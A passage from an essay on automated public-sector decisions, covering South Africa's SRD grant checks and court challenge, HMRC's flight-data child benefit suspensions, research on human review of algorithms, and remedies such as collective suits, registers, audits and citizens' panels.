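The two organisations that brought the case say that the database checks have an error rate of 33 per cent and that 99 per cent of appeals fail (Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). A high failure rate for appeals proves little alone, since most should fail if most original decisions are correct. But if the error rate is near 33 per cent, the appeals process must be leaving many mistakes uncorrected.

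The High Court of South Africa says that grant approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when stricter rules took effect. The drop doesn't measure the software's errors, because the new rules also changed the income limit and applications roughly halved. But the judge concluded that the government was using unreliable checks to reduce the cost of the grant.

The government's strongest argument is that it has to check millions of applications cheaply, and the judge agreed that there was a huge risk of abuse. allAfrica's *South Africa* reports the government's warning that expanding the grant as the court ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't justify saving money through mistakes. Parliament could openly reduce the grant or lower the income limit, and voters could object. A faulty check of bank accounts also limits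 spending, but it does so by excluding people whose relatives happened to send them money that month.

The judge ordered the government to accept applications in person, and Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) notes that unsuccessful applicants must also be able to present new evidence. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 but had not given its judgment by 25 November. In South Africa an appeal normally suspends the original order, so the win in January 2025 may have changed little for someone in Thandi's position. Damons reports that the case also delayed a plan for permanent income support, because the treasury insisted on waiting for the judgment.

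### Britain: stopping payments before asking questions

In August 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, began using flight data to find people who had moved abroad but still received child benefit. It opened 23,794 enquiries, stopped the payments immediately and asked the families to prove that they lived in Britain.

The travel data were a poor guide to where people lived. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that the data included people who had cancelled a trip, and missed the return of people who flew out and came back by ferry or train. In a pilot, HMRC first checked tax records to see whether a parent still worked in Britain. It later dropped this check from the start of the process because it had to use temporary staff and thought the check was too complicated for them. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently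 reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports that one father, Simon Pilbrow, took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023. They flew out of Heathrow and back, but HMRC told him it had no record of his return.

An agency that wants to stop a benefit normally has to show that the claimant isn't entitled to it. Here a gap in the flight data was enough, and the family had to prove HMRC wrong. For trips to most European countries, parents received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC also asked for documents such as bank statements, travel bookings, and letters from a school and a doctor. The data went back five years, so some parents had to account for trips they could hardly remember.

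Fewer families were wrongly affected than early reports suggested. HMRC told MPs in January that 17,048 families had their payments back by the end of December (PublicTechnology, *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle*, 2026). HMRC later revised its data. The table compares the January figure with those in a September 2026 letter from HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026).

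| Position at | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,600 |
| December 2025, revised | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

About 61 per cent of the families whose cases HMRC had closed by July were entitled to the money, compared with the 72 per cent the first figure implied. Even the later numbers are uncertain. HMRC assumed that people who didn't reply had left the country, though some may have missed the letter or given up. But it also began letting parents confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it may have cleared some who had moved.

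HMRC has a reasonable case for the scheme itself. It found about 9,300 people who were not entitled to the benefit, estimates that it saved £60 million, and troubled far fewer families than if it had asked everyone to reapply. It also changed its process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging and had settled 76 per cent of the eligible families' cases by mid-November, so these families got relief much faster than the Dutch parents did.

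Stopping payments before families can answer is much harder to defend. Child benefit was then £26.05 a week for the eldest child and £17.25 for each other child. Paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for one more month would have cost roughly £1 million if each had one child, or £1.7 million if each had two. HMRC could have reclaimed much of this later. Since March 2026 it has given families a month to answer before it stops any payment. Marks reports that almost half of the roughly 650 new cases closed by July were ineligible, so HMRC still seems able to find incorrect claims under the fairer procedure.

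A successful pilot can still miss problems, as happened in Northern Ireland. Many people there fly out of the United Kingdom and return through Dublin, so they appeared never to have come home. Of the 826 claimants investigated there, 744 were eligible. An HMRC official told MPs that the pilot had probably looked at only 140 cases in Northern Ireland, too few to reveal the problem.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, had decided to suspend the payments. If so, a right to have a human reconsider an automated decision would not have helped these families, because in law a human had already decided.

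### Do human reviewers correct the software?

Evidence from Poland suggests that reviewers may change few automated decisions. In 2014 the government introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Job centre staff could move people to a different group, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. If the software was wrong one time in ten, staff corrected at most 6 per cent of its mistakes. Poland later abolished the system.

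In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. He argued that the policies can even do harm, by making a faulty system look safe and shifting the blame for its errors to the officials who use it.

Other research is more encouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In an experiment with members of the public, people followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants, who were tested shortly after the childcare scandal, did not show this pattern, and the researchers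 suspected that the scandal had made them more careful.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied real decisions at an American child welfare hotline that used software to score the risk to children. A technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They could see other information about each family, which may explain why they did better than the reviewers in South Africa, who saw only the information the software used.

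The design of the review also affects how well people catch errors. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked people to improve meals with the help of an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Participants followed its wrong suggestions less often if they had to make their own choice first, or wait for the suggestion, than if they saw the suggestion with an explanation straight away. They also liked these versions least. An agency that chooses a review screen by asking staff which they prefer may therefore choose the one with which they catch the fewest errors.

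These studies suggest that human reviewers can help if they have information the software lacks, enough time, and permission to disagree. Airports test security staff by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A benefits agency could similarly add invented cases with known mistakes to its reviewers' work and publish how many they catch. Without a test of this kind, the presence of a reviewer is weak evidence that appeals work.

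### Losses too small to appeal

All these safeguards work only if there is a decision to contest and contesting it is worth the trouble. Small interventions often meet neither condition. An employee whose canteen app moves the burger to the second screen receives no notice, and Article 22 would not cover the change because its effect on her isn't significant. The agency also hasn't made a mistake about her that a reviewer could correct.

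Even where an appeal exists, a person who counts only money and time will use it only if

p × L > c,

where p is the chance of winning, L the loss and c the cost of appealing. Suppose a default savings plan charges 400,000 people £15 a year too much. Each would have an 80 per cent chance of winning an appeal that takes £40 worth of time. The expected gain is £12, so nobody appeals, and savers lose £6 million a year. An official who judges the plan by the number of complaints will think that it is working perfectly.

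Defenders of nudges can reply that people who can opt out don't need an appeal, because opting out is quicker, requires no reasons and always succeeds. This works for someone who notices a default and wants to change it for herself. But opting out leaves the default in place for everyone else and gives her no say over the system's goals. For example, if she opts out of a default savings rate to save less, she still can't question why the government wants her to save more.

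Agencies can also underestimate the burden of decisions that do reach people. Before its child benefit exercise, HMRC predicted only a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible families, and expected this to affect less than 1 per cent of recipients. The forecast included a little paperwork for each family but not the effects on a household when the money stops.

### Challenging the system as a whole

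People with small losses can do more by suing together. If the 400,000 savers could bring one claim at a cost of £500,000, an 80 per cent chance of recovering £6 million would easily justify it. The South African case was also collective, because two organisations challenged the rules for everyone rather than a single refusal. Courts are less useful when the complaint is that a welfare target, such as steering people towards salad, is unwise, because judges usually ask whether an agency acted lawfully and rationally, and such a target passes both tests.

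An objection to the target itself therefore needs a different procedure. American federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation, invite comments and answer the important ones before the regulation takes effect. A government could do the same with the objective of an optimising system. The canteen agency would have to announce that it intended to maximise the share of lunches containing vegetables, and staff could point out that adding lettuce nobody eats would raise that share. Organised groups would probably send most of the comments, as they do with regulations, so the agency would also need to seek out people who rarely write in.

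People need to know that a system exists before they can object to it, which is the argument for public registers. The Dutch government opened a national register of algorithms in December 2022. Britain has a similar scheme for central government, but a parliamentary committee found that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025. Even a complete register would tell Ruth, the woman with 200 defaults, only which systems exist. She would learn more from a personal page listing each default and score that public bodies had applied to her and each targeted message they had sent her.

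Auditors can check government algorithms in ways that citizens can't. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine of them and found that six failed to meet basic requirements. But it examined each one separately, so it could not detect harm caused by several algorithms in combination. To audit combined effects, auditors could choose 1,000 residents at random and record every default, message, suspension and penalty each had received in a year, along with the money lost and the hours spent responding. These records are very sensitive, so the residents would have to agree, and those who refused might be the ones with the most to object to.

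Expiry dates make officials defend a system again after they have seen its results, and Parliament required one for the power over pension investments. The child benefit case suggests that a fixed date isn't enough. A cross-government board approved HMRC's use of the flight data after the pilot, and HMRC then dropped the tax check and lengthened the letter. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had no duty to tell the board about changes it made after the pilot. The board has since introduced a yearly check, but HMRC's changed process took only three months to stop payments to more than 14,000 eligible families. Ending approval whenever an agency removes a safeguard would be safer. Software that revises itself every day would need a different rule, such as limits on what it may change without new approval.

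Citizens' panels can consider trade-offs that auditors and judges tend to avoid. In 2019, two 18-member juries in Coventry and Manchester spent several days deciding when AI decisions should come with explanations if providing them made the system less accurate. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) report that the jurors generally preferred accuracy in medical cases but gave explanations at least as much weight in recruitment and criminal justice. The results suggest that ordinary people can make distinctions that would be lost under a single rule for all AI systems.

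A similar panel could have considered whether HMRC should give families a month's notice even if this cost over £1 million. But organisers can influence the outcome by choosing the questions and experts, and 18 people can't authorise a policy on behalf of millions. Pettit's idea of shared control also requires more than the chance to advise. A panel would come closer to meeting that standard if the agency had to suspend a disputed change until elected representatives had voted on the panel's objection.
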